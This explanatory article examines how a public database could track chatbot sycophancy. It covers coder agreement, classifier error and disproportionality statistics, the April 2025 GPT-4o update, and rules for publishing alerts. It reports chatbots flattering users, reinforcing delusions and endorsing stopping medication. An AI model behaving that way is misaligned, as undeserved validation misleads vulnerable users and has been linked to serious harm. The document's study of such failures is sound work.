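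Moore and colleagues' paper gives the share of chatbot messages showing sycophantic behaviour as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* mistakenly applies the 70% figure to all the messages in the logs.

The researchers developed their codebook by reading the logs, discussing what they found and reducing 53 draft codes to 28. Each code has a description, exclusions and examples. Six of the codes cover sycophancy. The researchers then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted every message, given the three messages before it. To check the results, they labelled 20 messages for each code themselves.

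| Sycophancy code | Average share of each person's chatbot messages | Gemini's labels that the researchers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praises, encourages or reassures the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restates what the user wrote | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Claims a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Claims that other people admire the user | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |
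| Explains away contrary evidence | 2.7% | None in the sample |

The two codes for praise and restatement include a lot of ordinary warmth. A message reassuring a grieving user would count under the first, whether or not it endorsed anything false. The last code is closest to the stricter definition, and it applied to only 2.7% of messages. The figure of more than 70% is therefore better read as the share of chatbot messages with at least one affirming or flattering feature, not as the share that were undeserved flattery.

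The labels are also uncertain. Across all 28 codes, Gemini's agreement with the researchers' majority verdict was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the researchers' agreement with one another, 0.61. But in the half of the check that used randomly chosen messages, the researchers confirmed only 19 of the 49 labels Gemini applied. Moore and colleagues sensibly recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

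The 19 people were also a selected group. They or their families had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions or weren't in English. There was no comparison group, so the study can't show whether chatbots flattered these people more than other users, or whether flattery caused the delusions. Two people supplied almost half the messages. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the messages for which the researchers could identify the model, but they couldn't identify it for nine participants.

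The study is still valuable because it shows in detail what chatbots wrote during harmful conversations. Its codes could help an editor find the important passages in a transcript of several thousand messages. The editor would then have to read them and decide whether the praise was deserved.

### How well do two coders agree?

Suppose two coders independently judge 100 reports:

| | Second coder: sycophantic | Second coder: not | Total |
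|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: sycophantic** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **First coder: not** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 reports. But both coders labeled most of the reports negative, so they would agree on many of them even if they assigned their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ.

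Each coder marks 30% of reports as sycophantic. By chance, both would mark the same report as sycophantic 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, and both would mark it as not sycophantic 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. The expected agreement is therefore 58%, and

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The coders' agreement exceeded chance by only about half as much as it could have. The table shows that they agreed on only 20 of the 40 reports that at least one of them considered sycophantic. With only one coder, the database's list of cases would have depended heavily on who that coder was.

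The coders should discuss the 20 disagreements and look for a pattern. If one coder keeps counting sympathy as endorsement, the codebook needs a clearer rule and an example. They should then test the new rule on different reports. A higher kappa would show that they apply the rules more consistently, although they could still be making the same mistakes.

### How many of a classifier's positives are right?

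A database with thousands of reports may use a classifier, software that labels reports automatically. Suppose it labels 10,000 reports, of which 200 (2%) really describe sycophancy. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the real cases, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged.

- It finds 180 of the 200 real cases and misses 20.
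- It wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 reports, which is 490.
- It flags 670 reports in total, and 180 / 670, or about 27%, are right.

Nearly three-quarters of the flagged reports are mistakes because reports that don't describe sycophancy far outnumber those that do. If 30% of the reports described sycophancy, as might happen with a form designed for such complaints, the same classifier would be correct for about 89% of the reports it flagged. Testing a classifier on a balanced set of examples can therefore make it look much better than it will be in use.

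The classifier could still save an editor a lot of work. At ten minutes each, 670 reports take about 112 hours to read, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000. The editor should also read a random sample of the rejected reports, since the 20 missed cases are among them.

The danger lies in publishing the classifier's total as a finding. It would suggest that 6.7% of reports describe sycophancy, more than three times the real share. If the database knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct the total by subtracting the expected false alarms:

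(0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

This recovers the true 2%, but only because the error rates are known exactly. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 6% instead of 5% would give a share of about 0.8%, which misses more than half the cases.

Changing the classifier can also change the results when the chatbots haven't changed. When Pulipaka and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the SycEval replies, it flagged 93 of the 400 exchanges as sycophantic. Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged only 40 with the same instructions and replies. A database that made this switch between two years could have reported a 57% fall in sycophancy. To avoid this, it would need to run the new classifier on the old reports and compare both classifiers with a sample that people had labelled.

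## Finding patterns across many reports

Once a database holds several thousand labelled reports, researchers can look for patterns that no single report would show, such as one version of a chatbot receiving an unusually large share of the complaints about sycophancy. Drug regulators have long searched reports of side effects this way, and they know that the results can easily mislead.

### How drug regulators look for warning signs

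In the United States, patients, doctors and manufacturers report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For years, reports about drugs went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), and reports about vaccines into the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform that replaces FAERS and also displays the vaccine reports. The agency had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases, and it now plans to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly.

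These systems collect early warnings along with many coincidences, because nobody has to prove that a product caused the problem. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* defines an adverse event as any health problem that happens after a vaccination, which would include a heart attack the day after a flu jab.

FDA staff regularly search the reports for possible new risks. When they find one, they enter it in a tracking system and add it to a public quarterly list. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that a drug's appearance on the list means only that the agency is evaluating it. The agency may then decide that the drug is not associated with the risk, change the label, gather more data or have the drug withdrawn.

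Part of the search is statistical. Software looks for disproportionality, meaning that one kind of problem makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. In January 2021, about a month into the US vaccination campaign, the FDA was running this search weekly on vaccine reports and had found no result above its threshold for any COVID-19 vaccine. In its slides, the FDA describes the method as "hypothesis generating" and warns that a statistical signal is not the same as a safety signal. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) calls its own results "signals of disproportionate reporting", which is accurate because they measure only reporting.

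People still have to read the reports that the software flags. Marie Lindquist, a former director of an international drug-monitoring centre in Sweden, told The BMJ that good monitoring needs prompt data, reviewers with clinical expertise and adequate follow-up. An AI database would need reviewers as skilled at reading transcripts as clinical reviewers are at reading drug reports.

### The proportional reporting ratio

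A regulator knows how many reports it has received about a drug, but often doesn't know how many people took it. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) doesn't require that number, because it compares reports only with other reports. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) applied the ratio to the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions.

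Suppose an AI database has 4,000 reports, and 400 of them concern one version of a chatbot, version A:

| | Sycophancy | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version A** | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| **All other versions** | 180 | 3,420 | 3,600 |

If *a* and *b* are the two numbers in the first row, and *c* and *d* the two in the second, then

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (60 / 400) / (180 / 3,600) = 15% / 5% = 3

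If version A's reports had the same mix of problems as all the other reports, 20 of its 400 (5%) would concern sycophancy, but 60 do.

To see whether chance could explain the difference, a researcher can calculate the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

SE = √[1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*)] ≈ 0.14

This gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2.3 to 3.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But if version A had only 20 reports and three concerned sycophancy, the ratio would still be 3 and the interval would run from about 1 to nearly 9. Screening rules therefore usually require a minimum number of reports as well as a high ratio. Comparing 50 versions across 20 kinds of problem would mean 1,000 comparisons, and about 25 of them could look significantly high by chance alone.

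The ratio depends on shares of reports, so it can change even when the flattery hasn't. Suppose version A's other complaints include 200 about a billing error. If the company had fixed the error before anyone complained, sycophancy would make up 60 of 200 reports, and the ratio would be 6.

A surge of reports about a notorious product can also hide a problem in another one. If a lawsuit prompted 600 more people to report sycophancy in an older model, sycophancy would account for 780 of the 4,200 reports about other versions, or nearly 19%. Version A's ratio would fall to 0.8 and the signal would disappear, even though its own 60 reports hadn't changed. Researchers can check for this by excluding the older model and recalculating the ratio.

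### Adding the number of users

Suppose the companies disclose that version A has 100 million users and the other versions have 200 million combined. Version A then has 0.6 sycophancy reports per million users (60 / 100), and the others have 0.9 (180 / 200). By this measure, the suspect version looks better than the others.

The two results don't contradict each other. Version A received only four reports of any kind per million users, while the others received 18. The ratio of the sycophancy rates is the PRR multiplied by the ratio of these overall rates:

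3 × (4 / 18) ≈ 0.67 = 0.6 / 0.9

The PRR shows that sycophancy makes up an unusually large share of complaints from version A's users, while the rate shows that they file fewer sycophancy reports per person. An engineer working on version A could use the PRR to decide what to investigate first, whereas someone choosing between chatbots would be more interested in the rate.

But neither figure measures how often a chatbot flatters people, because both also depend on how many of those people file a report. If version A's users were half as likely as other users to report the same experience, perhaps because fewer of them had heard of the database, the true comparison would be 1.2 against 0.9.

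The comparison also depends on how long each version has been in use. If version A had been out for four weeks and the others for a year, each with a steady number of users, its rate per week of use would be nearly nine times as high as theirs. A company could truthfully publish whichever denominator made it look best, so a database should collect all three: the number of users, the number of conversations and the dates of use.

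### How press coverage could create the signal

The FDA warns that publicity affects whether people report an event, and that its reports can't be used to calculate how common an event is. In the example, a single newspaper article could have produced the whole signal. Suppose version A had 20 sycophancy reports out of 360, or 5.6%, for a ratio of 1.1. An article then says that version A flatters users, and 40 readers who have noticed the same thing report it. Version A now has 60 sycophancy reports out of 400 and a ratio of 3.

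All 40 readers may be telling the truth, but the ratio is misleading because users of other chatbots had similar experiences and no article prompted them to report. Researchers could check for this effect by comparing the date of each report with the date of the conversation it describes. If the conversations are spread over six months but the reports all arrived in the week after the article, the surge in reports is probably due more to the article than to a change in the chatbot.

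Publicity can also create a record when nobody has been harmed. In April 2026 the OECD's monitor added an entry about researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London who had tested five chatbots with simulated users who had psychosis. OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) says the monitor treated the event as an incident because use of xAI's chatbot Grok had "directly led to harm". A count of incidents by product would therefore include one for Grok that came from a test with no real users.

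### ChatGPT's 35 incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded 346 incidents in 2025. According to Voice&Data, the online security outlet Cybernews reviewed them and found that 35 named ChatGPT, while Grok, Claude and Gemini were each named in 11. These counts make ChatGPT look about three times as troublesome as any of the other three.

However, ChatGPT also has far more users. PolitiFact reported that it drew about 71% of generative AI traffic on the internet. Grok, Claude and Gemini together have at most about 29% of the traffic, but 33 mentions. Per unit of traffic, ChatGPT would have less than half as many incidents as the other three combined.

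This second ranking is no more reliable than the first. Web traffic is a poor measure of use because it can miss people who use an app or reach a model through another company's product. Most of the 346 incidents named no AI system, so the count of 35 is also uncertain. The ChatGPT incidents range from copyright disputes in German courts to harm to mental health, and anyone studying sycophancy would have to separate these before making comparisons.

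### Treating AI incidents like an outbreak

Epidemiologists also work with late and incomplete reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt epidemiological methods to the AIID. McGregor, a co-author, founded the database, which makes the paper's unflattering findings about it more credible.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments often couldn't estimate the number of infections precisely, so they decided which phase the outbreak was in and acted accordingly. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

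- **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened.
- **Rare occurrence:** incidents are sporadic and few relative to use.
- **Rapid expansion:** incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
- **Endemic and unmitigated:** the rate has settled at a high level.
- **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm.
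- **Rare and mitigated:** controls work, though some risk remains.

To identify the phase, they first correct the number of incidents for reporting delays, the amount of use and media attention. They then use statistical software to look for points where the corrected rate shifts.

They tested the method on self-driving cars because California law requires companies to report data they could check it against. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and the distance their cars drove each year. The AIID supplied 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

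The AIID and the state's records hardly agreed. Their monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, and shifting one series by up to six months in either direction did not produce a significant match. The researchers also used each source to assign a phase to each month, and the phases matched 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, so the AIID was almost useless for identifying the phase that the state's records implied.

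The comparison is a little harsh on the AIID. It had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and those months could never match the state's records because companies reported at least one collision to the state every month. The dates the paper gives for the comparison also span 74 months, not 85. Correcting for these problems is unlikely to make the AIID compare well, but the exact figures need checking.

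From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of AIID incidents stayed roughly flat, but the number per million miles driven fell. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incidents to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. Their evidence for a falling rate is weak, because with a p-value of 0.274, a trend at least as steep would appear by chance about one time in four. Their broader argument doesn't depend on that trend, because without mileage data nobody could test whether the rate had changed.

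Long reporting delays also make the most recent months look safer than they were. Reports about self-driving incidents arrived 170 days after the event on average, compared with a median of one day for deepfake incidents since 2021. Reports of sycophancy will probably be slow too, since people may need months to recognise the harm.

Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 deepfake incidents. No official record of deepfake use exists, so they instead counted the stars given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Incidents surged in 2023, but the corrected series rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months. This result held when they varied their assumptions. But stars measure interest in a tool, not how many people commit fraud with it, and they had no records like California's to check the corrected date against.

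They conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. To show how, they excluded Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising those cars, and read the remaining AIID reports for signs of change. They picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This is a sensible way to use the database, but the researchers had already seen the state's data, so the exercise can't show how well experts would judge the phase without it.

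Experts' public statements can also influence the data collected afterwards. In early 2026 the AIID's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. If readers of that article then submitted more stories about deepfakes, the AIID's counts would partly reflect the attention it had attracted.

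### The GPT-4o update, day by day

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of sycophancy rising suddenly in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published the following week.

Besides adding the reward based on users' ratings, the update aimed to improve how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the reward signal that had restrained sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

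Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including its behaviour tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with other users'. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy and did not yet incorporate its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance. The only evidence against release was the expert testers' doubts, some of them about tone and style, and OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results.

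| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI decides that the model's behaviour is unacceptable, and late that night it changes the standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
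| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its full explanation |

By then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance and had said too little about the changes in its release notes.

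OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to a later article in The Decoder, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the model's tone had found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Managers reportedly approved it anyway because people who tried it came back to ChatGPT more often. If this account is right, a sycophancy test might not have stopped the release, since managers had already been warned. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the testers' notes.

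### Could a public database have been fast enough?

A database wouldn't have needed many reports to reveal the change. If 5% of reports about ChatGPT normally concerned sycophancy, one or two would be expected among 30 reports arriving on Saturday 26 April. Nine would have been a clear warning, because nine or more would occur by chance on fewer than one in 10,000 such days.

Getting those nine reports by Saturday would have been much harder. Users would have had to recognise the flattery, know about the database and fill in a form within a day or two. The editors would have had to work through the weekend. They could have noticed the change only by sorting reports by conversation date, because ChatGPT's model was called GPT-4o both before and after the update.

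The existing databases are slower than this. The OECD's monitor might have produced an entry at about the time of the rollback, and the AIID often takes months. Even a perfect public database would probably have saved a day at most, since OpenAI could see how all its users were responding and still took until Sunday to decide. OpenAI also had a warning from jokes on social media, and a reporting form could not easily have provided one sooner.

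A database could have been more useful afterwards. With 200 dated conversations from that weekend, researchers could have studied what the withdrawn version wrote instead of relying on screenshots chosen for being funny. They could also have compared those conversations with ones from March to find out how much the rollback had achieved.

### Harm that built up over months

According to The Decoder, the version that OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems. Some users had already noticed them. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, describes emails that OpenAI's executives received in March 2025 about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT. That same month, researchers published a study with troubling findings about ChatGPT's heaviest users. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very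 long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea made no progress for months.

The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, according to an extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations during 2025. Digital Trends, which summarised the report, adds that some of the cases involved other models and that OpenAI faced at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o.

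These harms would be harder to find in a chart than the April update, which should have made complaints rise and fall suddenly within a week. A model that had encouraged delusions at a steady rate since its release would produce no such jump. Disproportionality could help only if the database held enough reports about less sycophantic models. If every popular model flattered its users to the same degree, every ratio would be close to 1.

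A count of deaths can't show whether GPT-4o increased the risk either. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, which is close to the worldwide rate, about 72,000 of those users would die by suicide each year whatever the chatbot wrote, and a difference of seven would be undetectable. The seven cases still matter, because reading a transcript may show that ChatGPT encouraged a particular person.

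The users of a model can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI intended to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but kept it available until 13 February 2026. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reports that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Near the end, 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it on a given day, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima. Those users had to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a menu for each new chat.

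People who went to that trouble were probably more attached to GPT-4o than the average user had been a year earlier. This change in who was using the model could therefore have raised the number of reports per user during those months, even if the model itself stayed the same. OpenAI officials nevertheless said they withdrew GPT-4o partly because its harmful outcomes were difficult to contain.

### What tests of later models found

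Testers can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving every model the same conversations. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, did this in August 2026 with 77 model variants and 157 simulated users, many written as difficult cases. Other software scored more than 50,000 conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour that clinicians had helped define. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%.

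This is a large improvement, though the worst of the newest models still failed in more than a third of conversations. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, because the companies no longer offered them in their apps. That may matter, since *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between models' behavior in the app and through the developer interface. In its tests of the app, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, but even updated models behaved badly a substantial part of the time.

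The New York and London researchers whose tests appear in the OECD's monitor found a similar difference between OpenAI's models. GPT-4o often reinforced delusions, as did Grok and Gemini, while GPT-5.2 and Claude responded more safely. Three separate groups therefore agree that OpenAI's later models do better than GPT-4o, and their agreement is stronger evidence than any of their exact percentages.

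OpenAI's own figures also suggest improvement. The company claims that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that after the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts, 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of what it wanted. Digital Trends reports that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed OpenAI's policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

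A 1% failure rate per response can still matter in a long conversation. If failures were independent, a conversation with 50 responses would have a 39% chance of including at least one failure. The real chance is probably lower, because failures tend to occur together in the same conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so even rare failures would affect many people.

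None of these tests shows how much harm declined outside the laboratory. A drop in public reports after February 2026 could mean that models had become safer or that journalists had lost interest once GPT-4o was gone.

### Patterns by version, length and user group

| Pattern | What reports could reveal | What requires usage data | What requires an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Sycophancy is a larger share of one release's reports | Reports per user or per conversation | Whether the release flatters people more when given the same messages |
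| Conversation length | Sycophancy reports describe longer conversations than other reports do | How often conversations of each length go wrong | Whether length itself makes the model more sycophantic |
| User group | Some groups appear often in reports | How many people in each group use the product | Whether the model answers them differently |

Finding patterns by model version requires reports that identify the exact release. In August 2026, OpenAI released a new model called GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, while its coding tool, Codex, kept a July model with the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes them by month, but most users won't. If the August model were sycophantic and the July model were not, pooling their reports would hide part of the difference. An editor could usually separate the reports by asking which product the person used and when.

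Conversation length is harder to interpret. Suppose 70% of sycophancy reports involve conversations of more than 100 turns, compared with 20% of other reports. Analysts could find this pattern from the database's records alone, and it would be a good reason to test long conversations. But a 200-turn conversation gives a chatbot 20 times as many chances to go wrong as a 10-turn one. Illness may also lengthen conversations, if people who are already becoming unwell write more. A company could account for the extra chances by calculating the failure rate per reply at each length, but it would need a controlled test to separate the effect of length from the effect of illness.

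Such tests suggest that conversation length doesn't affect every model in the same way. 404 Media reported that in the New York and London study, the models that scored better on safety became more cautious as conversations went on. A general warning about long conversations would therefore be too broad.

Showing that a group of users is overrepresented in reports requires a comparison group. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. That figure would be ordinary if about 60% of all the centre's psychosis patients were in a first episode, but if only 20% were, first-episode patients would be about three times as common among the AI cases as among psychosis patients overall. Even then, the difference might arise because doctors ask new patients more questions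 about what they had been doing before they fell ill.

A public database will rarely have reliable diagnoses for the people in its reports, and asking for them would discourage some people from reporting. Its operators could instead look for groups that are easier to identify, such as teenagers or people using a coaching persona, and ask companies how many users are in each.

Companies could answer the question about versions before a release by changing what they measure in A/B tests. OpenAI's April 2025 test was well designed to show the update's effects, because it compared users of two versions at the same time, without news coverage distorting the results. But it measured whether people liked the answers. Reviewers could also have scored a sample of conversations for praise of dangerous or ruinous plans. If an update raised the share of such conversations from 1% to 1.5%, about 7,700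 conversations from each group would usually be enough to detect the increase, provided the reviewers labelled them accurately.

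## Publishing records and getting a response

Suppose reports and repeated tests both show that a new version of a chatbot encourages people to stop taking prescribed medication. The database's editors have to decide how much to publish, how much warning to give the company, and how to reach people who can act. More users may stop their medication if the editors wait too long, but publishing a mistake may damage a company that did nothing wrong and make others less willing to cooperate.

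### Choices at release

| Choice | Case for openness | Case for caution | Reasonable default for sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text or summary | Readers can judge the reply themselves | A transcript can identify the user and other people | A summary with excerpts the user has approved |
| Company named or not | Users can't act on a warning about "a chatbot" | Naming a company may expose a confidential source inside it | Name the product and version unless this would expose a source |
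| At once or after a delay | The chatbot keeps giving the advice during the delay | The company may spot an error | Two weeks for complaints, a day or two for urgent test results |
| Open download or controlled access | Outsiders can check the editors' work | Copies survive after editors correct the original | Open records, controlled transcripts |

Security researchers often delay publication because attackers could use the details before a fix exists. Details of a chatbot's flattery are much less useful to attackers, so the main reasons to wait are accuracy and fairness to the company. But OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update after four days, so a warning held back for two weeks would have reached users after the update was gone.

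Open downloads let outsiders find mistakes. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) used a copy of the AI Incident Database (AIID) downloaded on 10 March 2025 and found that most of the reports labelled as company responses were not company responses. But if the editors had withdrawn a record on 11 March, that copy would still have contained it. The database should therefore date each release and list what has changed since the last one.

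### How SaferProducts.gov handles unverified complaints

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) publishes complaints about household products on SaferProducts.gov without first establishing that the product caused the harm. The CPSC counts a risk of injury as harm (CPSC, 2025), so someone can report a cot that nearly trapped a baby.

CPSC once had much less freedom to publish. CPSC (2010) describes older rules under which it had to notify the manufacturer, let it comment, and take reasonable steps to ensure that the information was accurate and fair. In 1980, in a case brought by television makers, the Supreme Court held that these rules also covered accident reports requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress later exempted complaints sent to the new database, as CPSC's *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database* (2010) explains, and replaced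 the old rules with a process that has a deadline:

1. CPSC sends the complaint to the manufacturer, which can comment on it or claim that it is materially inaccurate.
2. If CPSC finds an inaccuracy before publication, it resolves it first.
3. If CPSC hasn't decided by the tenth business day after sending the complaint, it publishes anyway.
4. If it later finds an inaccuracy, it corrects or removes the information within seven business days.

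CPSC publishes the manufacturer's comment with the complaint or as soon as practicable afterwards (CPSC, 2014). CPSC's *Consumer* FAQ defines a material inaccuracy as false or misleading information important enough to affect a reasonable consumer's decision about the product. A manufacturer that objects must prove the inaccuracy and state whether CPSC could fix it without removing the whole complaint. CPSC prefers correcting a complaint to excluding it.

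The deadline matters most here, because without it a manufacturer could keep a complaint off the site by prolonging the argument. A manufacturer can still go to court. In 2011 one using the name "Company Doe" sued CPSC to stop it publishing a report that linked its product to a baby's death. A federal judge in Maryland ruled for the company in 2012 and sealed much of the case. Consumer groups appealed against the secrecy. In 2014 an appeals court held that the judge should have kept the records open and made the company use its real name, but the ruling against publishing the report stood.

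A database of AI failures would face similar disputes, because a chatbot's role in a death is often plausible but unproven. A law requires the CPSC to publish, whereas a non-profit would have no such mandate and would have to pay its own lawyers.

A sycophancy database could copy CPSC's deadline, burden of proof and published comments, but it should treat factual objections differently from disagreements about judgement. If a company shows that the user deleted a warning from the transcript, the editor should correct the record. If the company thinks the praise was reasonable, it can say so in its comment. If editors had to resolve these disagreements themselves, they would have to decide how much encouragement is too much before they could publish anything.

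Editors would also have to check companies' comments for private information, because a company defending its chatbot might quote what the user had written about an illness or a marriage. CPSC can withhold a comment in the public interest, for instance because it is obscene, and an AI database could reserve the same right to protect users.

### From a pattern to an alert

Most records can stay in the database until someone searches for them, but editors should issue an alert when a pattern is serious enough that people need to know about it now. They should decide in advance what triggers an alert, to avoid accusations of singling out a company. They might investigate when three independent reports describe the same behaviour in the same version within 30 days, or when a single report describes a death or serious illness.

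In the medication example, an editor would read the reports and check that one news article hadn't prompted them all. A tester would then compare the new version with the previous one. If the new version endorsed stopping medication much more often, the editors would send the results to the company, give it two days to point out errors, and then publish them.

NASA sends its aviation alerts to whoever can fix the hazard. A sycophancy alert should also go to users and clinicians, who can act before the company changes anything. These readers need different information:

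| Reader | What to include | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Exact version, app or developer interface, settings, messages, replies, number of runs, scoring rules and a comparison | "Version 5.1, phone app, memory off, no persona. Endorsed stopping without medical advice in 60 of 200 conversations; version 5.0 did so in 10 of 200. Full test attached." |
| User | The behaviour in plain words and a safe action | "This chatbot may encourage you to stop prescribed medication. Talk to your doctor or pharmacist before changing your dose. If you have already stopped, contact them today." |
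| Clinician | What to ask patients, where to report cases, and what is uncertain | "If a patient stops treatment unexpectedly, ask whether they discussed it with a chatbot. The tests don't show how often this happens to real patients." |

The advice to users doesn't mention flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, many people described a sycophantic chatbot as objective or honest, so a user told that a chatbot flatters people may assume the warning is about someone else. "Talk to your doctor" is useful even to a user who thinks the chatbot was right.

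Developers may benefit from people's reports even if they monitor their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Such monitors may be worse at detecting undeserved praise than service failures, because the chatbot appears to be working normally.

### What 42 attorneys general asked for

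A public alert reaches only the people who see it, but the company can contact everyone who used the faulty version. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, asked 13 companies to notify such users directly. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the recipients, which include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and makers of companion chatbots such as Replika.

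In their letter, the Attorneys General (2025) linked sycophantic and "delusional" outputs to deaths, poisonings and hospital stays for psychosis. They warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking state law, and asked them to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026. Several would give the public information that outside databases lack:

- **Testing.** Companies would test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release and publish the results before rollout. Independent researchers could also test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval.
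- **Detection and response.** Companies would publish timelines for detecting and responding to these outputs, such as a response within 24 hours for high-risk ones. They would keep a public log of incidents and corrections, describe the specific changes they made to training and evaluation, and publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy.
- **Notice to users.** Companies would "promptly, clearly, and directly" tell users who had been exposed to potentially harmful outputs.

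The attorneys general also wanted companies to recall a chatbot if they couldn't stop dangerous outputs, and pointed them to the CPSC's recall checklist as an example. A company can recall a chatbot much more easily than a cot, because it can restore an earlier version without asking customers to return anything.

These are mostly good demands, but some of the terms are too loose to enforce. The letter defines a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, which would include a wrong date for a battle. It doesn't define "response", so a company could meet the 24-hour target with an automatic email.

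Notifying users would be the hardest demand to carry out. If a company with a billion users notified one in a thousand each week, it would send a million notices a week, and people would soon ignore them. Notices, like alerts, should probably cover only confirmed faults with serious consequences. The company could notify everyone who had used the affected version, but to target notices more precisely, it would have to search people's conversations about their medication.

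### What happened after the deadline

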